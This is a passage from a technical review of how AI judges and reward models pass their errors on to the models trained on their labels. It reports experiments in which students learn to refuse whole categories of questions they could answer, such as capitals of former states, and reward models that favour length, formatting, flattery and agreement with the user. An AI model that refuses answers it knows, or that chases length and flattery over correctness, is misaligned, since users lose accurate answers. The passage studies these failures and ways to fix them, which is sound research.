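The performance gap recovered does not work in the reversed setup, because it assumes that training on gold labels would make the student better than its supervisor. In the PaLM 2 experiment on harmless replies, the student trained on human labels only matched the judge, so the formula divides by zero. For Qwen's process reward models, the judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, the small student trained on the judge's labels scored 46.5, and the one trained on human labels scored 56.5. Both students scored below the judge, so the formula divides one negative difference by another. It gives a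 recovered gap of 313%, even though the student trained on the judge's labels was almost 15 points worse than the judge.

Anchoring doesn't depend on which model is larger, since it only protects what the student knew before training. RM-Distiller's writing practice has a similar purpose. Le and colleagues tested ANCHOR only with supervisors smaller than the student, so whether it helps under a stronger judge is unknown.

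## Errors that a judge passes on

According to Lang and colleagues' theory, a consistent student tends to correct a judge's mistake if the judge got similar inputs right, and to copy it if the judge got all the similar inputs wrong. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports results from 814 reinforcement learning runs that fit the theory well. A judge's verdicts on single answers made almost no difference to how its student handled new questions. But when a judge rejected most of the correct answers to one kind of question, the student stopped answering nearly all questions of that kind, and its overall scores barely changed. Reward models pick up preferences for long answers and heavy formatting in a similar way.

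### Training a model to answer or abstain

The experiment trained two open chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rather than reward models. These students learned either to give a short answer to a factual question or to say "I don't know". A grader accepted or rejected each answer. The student scored 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run trained the student on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

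One grader was an answer key. Others were open language models that were about the students' size and saw only the question and the answer. Yue and Vance also used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge that could see the correct answer, and artificial graders whose mistakes they placed by hand.

Each open judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and the students trained with it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the answers, which required a threshold of 0.98 for the Qwen judge with the Llama student. At that threshold, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

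The general mechanism should also apply to reward models, because a judge's verdict can affect how a reward model scores a new input only through something the model detects in that input. The exact figures should differ, because a reward model can't abstain and learns from comparisons instead of single verdicts.

### Verdicts on single answers

A lenient judge accepts some wrong answers, and its student memorises them. A judge accepted its own student's wrong answers to the training questions 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but the difference was only three points on new questions. Yue and Vance also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, following a rule that no student could detect. After the students were trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, the rate expected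 by chance.

Students hardly picked up correct verdicts either. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with a rule that samples 32 answers per question from the untrained student and uses the most common one. The rule abstains as often as the trained student does, on the questions where the fewest samples agree. On a scale where all correct answers earn 100 and constant abstention earns 50, students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule on average. Students trained with Sonnet as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those trained with the judge that saw the correct answers scored 1.0 above, both within the margin of error.

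Training with these three graders corrected 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers per hundred new questions and turned 1.1 to 1.5 right answers wrong. Some of these changes came from the training process, since a student rewarded only for matching its own most common answer also changed a few answers. Compared with that student, the graders' knowledge added 0.4 to 1.2 points, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions. A penalty kept the students close to their starting point and each trained on only 750 questions, so longer training might pass on more.

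### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Before training, Llama gave the right capital for 187 of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and for all 65 present-day states on a second list. None of these questions appeared in its training data. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former states and 1% of the 65 present-day ones. When Yue and Vance blocked those words, it gave the right capital for 94% of the former states where it had used them, so training had left most of this knowledge intact.

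A few training examples caused this. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. To test whether such verdicts were enough to cause this, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and set only the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand. They did this with a lenient list, copied from the Qwen judge when it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and a strict list, copied from a Mistral judge that accepted only 35%.

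| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Llama, lenient list | Llama, strict list | Qwen, strict list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% refused | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | not run | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | not run | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 90% | 97% | 76% |

The table gives the share of former-state capitals that the student had known and then refused. Refusals of present-day capitals never exceeded 6%. Each figure is an average of two or three runs, which sometimes differed widely. With the strict list and no rejections among the twelve, the refusal rate was 9% in one Llama run and 54% in the other.

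Llama also became more extreme than its judges. The OLMo-2-13B judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training on that judge's labels, Llama abstained on 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward scheme explains much of this. If a judge rejects 84% of the answers of some kind, answering gets an average reward of 0.16, and the student does best by always abstaining. At a rejection rate of 46%, the average reward rises to 0.54, and the student does best by always answering.

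This arithmetic doesn't explain why Llama refused 85% of the capitals after its judge rejected only four of twelve answers, when answering would still have earned 0.67 on average. The Qwen student was less extreme and usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected.

A majority vote of five judges did not prevent the loss. The vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did, but at the strictest setting it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. Its students refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges shared so many mistakes that the vote was worth far fewer than five independent judges. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Sonnet's students refused none of the capitals, but Sonnet was more lenient because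 it graded at its default threshold.

Questions about countries were affected as well as questions about capitals. On 2,569 fresh questions, Llama students trained with the strict judges refused 83% of the questions of the form "In what country is X?" that Llama had reliably answered before training. Students trained with an equally strict grader that rejected answers at random refused 42%, and students trained with the answer key refused 3%. In one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories, so it is unclear how often such losses occur.

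### Why the totals hid the loss

Former-state capitals are too small a category to show up in the overall results. Llama had known only 11 of them among the 750 ordinary test questions, so losing them all affects 1.5% of the answers. With the lenient list, the model refused 11, 11 and 8 of these capitals in the three runs where the grader rejected all twelve training answers, and 0, 0 and 1 in the three runs where the grader accepted all twelve. Both groups of runs abstained on 6–8% of all test questions, and their average scores were 71.4 and 74.1, respectively.

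Training could look like a success when the Qwen judge was the grader. With the judge's threshold set so that it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama scored 81, compared with 82 at the default threshold, and its wrong answers fell from 18% to 6%. But it also refused to name 42% of the capitals of former states that it had been able to name before.

At the strictest setting, students trained on the judges' labels declined to answer 25.5 questions they knew the answer to for every 100 new questions. Students that were trained on random rejections and abstained equally often declined 26.6. The judges mainly changed which of these questions the students declined, with little effect on the number.

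### Length, formatting and familiar style

Yue and Vance measured how far an error spreads by dividing its effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. The ratio was 0.01 for the arbitrary wrong answers and about 0.8 for rejections of answers to recognisable kinds of question. It was 0.67 for a grader that usually accepted wrong answers of five words or more, because a student can give a long answer to any question. A reward model can recognise length and formatting just as easily, since every response it scores has them.

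AI judges often favour formatted answers and long ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs with identical content, one version in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that a small judge, Llama3-8B, favoured long, repetitive answers more than Llama3-70B or GPT-4 did. Wen and colleagues found that both GPT-4o and human annotators tended to prefer the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but the annotators tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large.

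A reward model can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose the judge picks the longer response in 60% of the pairs where the reward model can't detect any difference except length. The reward model then learns to score the longer response higher in all of those pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work that found this amplification in real data. The longer response won 56–63% of the time in public preference datasets, and reward models trained on them gave scores that rose strongly with length.

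The small student that Zhou and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's verdicts shows the same effect for style. On the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 34.3% as a prompted judge before training and 13.6% afterward. Another student, trained on a tenth as many instructions, scored 10.3% on these pairs, so more labels of the same kind hardly weakened the preference for attractive style, although they raised accuracy on pairs with matching styles from 47.8% to 62.3%. The problem was already common in 2024, when Liu and colleagues found that most reward models did worse than guessing on the hardest RM-Bench pairs.

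*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. A language model rewrote responses to have more of one feature while keeping the rest the same, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

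Part of the reward models' preference for lists came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two responses used lists, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. The models learned from a public collection of datasets, some with human labels, so the study doesn't isolate an AI judge's effect.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared two chatbots trained directly on preference pairs, one with GPT-4o's labels and one with labels that favoured the larger model's answer. The chatbot trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because GPT-4o favours longer responses and its labels passed on that bias.

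Reward models can also favour the writing of particular chatbots. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used ten language models to calculate how likely each of 4,800 responses was. A response that one model rates as much likelier than the others do resembles that model's style. The scores of all five reward models they tested, including three of the Skywork students, were correlated with this resemblance. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from model-written responses in the training data, but they did not trace its source.

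### Better on average, worse on one kind of pair

A reward model can average out a judge's random errors on most pairs while amplifying a systematic error on a few. An invented test has 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 100 of them the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Judge right | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
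| Short correct answer, long wrong answer | 100 | 40 (40%) | 10 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 820 (82%) |

The student's overall lead is the average of its leads on each kind of pair, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall lead = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points

The student is six points more accurate than its judge overall but 30 points less accurate when the correct answer is the shorter one. If such pairs made up a quarter of the test, the two models would be equally accurate, and if they made up more, the judge would be more accurate. Their share can grow during use, since a chatbot trained on the student's scores will learn to write longer answers.

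Zhou and colleagues trained an improved student on labels that GPT-4o and the dataset agreed on. The student narrowly beat GPT-4o on RewardBench's average but was 6.4 points less accurate on hard chat.

### Does balancing the data help?

One remedy is to change the training data so that long or heavily formatted responses lose more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o exaggerate one feature in losing responses, then trained the reward models further on these pairs. Afterwards the reward models disagreed with people on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their RewardBench scores stayed about the same. Most of the improvement was on pairs that tested vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeing with the user, because the reward models had favoured these features no more than people did.

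Developers can also overcorrect for a reward model's preference for wordy answers. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a wrong and a correct solution to the same grade-school math problem. The correct solution was either similar in length to the wrong one or padded to almost three times that length. An older reward model chose the correct solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for wordy answers, chose it less often when it was padded.

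Wang and colleagues kept the same pairs but changed how much each one counts in training. They estimated how giving a pair more weight would affect the reward model's loss on each RM-Bench difficulty level. They then retrained the model with weights that should make it better when the wrong answer has the more attractive style and worse when the right answer does. A second version set separate targets for each subject, such as code and mathematics.

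| Accuracy | Right answer has better style | Matching styles | Wrong answer has better style | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| New weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| New weights, targets by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The new weights shrank the accuracy gap between pairs where style helps and pairs where it misleads from 45 to 17 points. Accuracy on pairs with matching styles hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The weights were tuned to RM-Bench, so that test favours the method, and both versions lost accuracy on RewardBench 2. The first version also did much worse on safety prompts that a chatbot should answer, which Wang and colleagues traced to a small group of training pairs. Weights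 calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in 2- and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family, which suggests that much of the bias comes from the data.

Removing one preference can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a chatbot was trained on a Skywork reward model's scores minus a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right. Neither side effect occurred when it was trained without the penalty.

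A test on a fixed set of pairs can't reveal such a shift, because the shift appears only in the answers the chatbot writes after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this and reports that none of 30 published works on removing such biases provides the evidence needed to rule out a shift.

### Checking for losses before training

A developer can train on factual questions without a judge. Yue and Vance sampled each student's answer to a question 32 times before training, then rewarded the student for giving an answer that at least 20 of the samples agreed on, or for abstaining if there was no such answer. On average, these students scored within 0.2 points of students trained with the answer key, and they refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they had known. The method worked poorly for Qwen on one set of trivia questions,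 where it was often wrong even when most of its samples agreed. A developer therefore needs some labelled answers to choose the cutoff.

Yue and Vance suggest that a developer who does use a judge take the answers that the untrained student gives almost every time and measure what share of them the judge rejects for each kind of question. This needs no gold labels. Their judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 39–46% of all such answers. For Llama, the rejection rate predicted fairly well which of ten kinds of question the students would later refuse most (rank correlation 0.65). But questions about capitals had the lowest rate of the ten, 18%, because most of those in the training data concerned familiar countries. The check would have missed the former states unless the developer had counted them separately.
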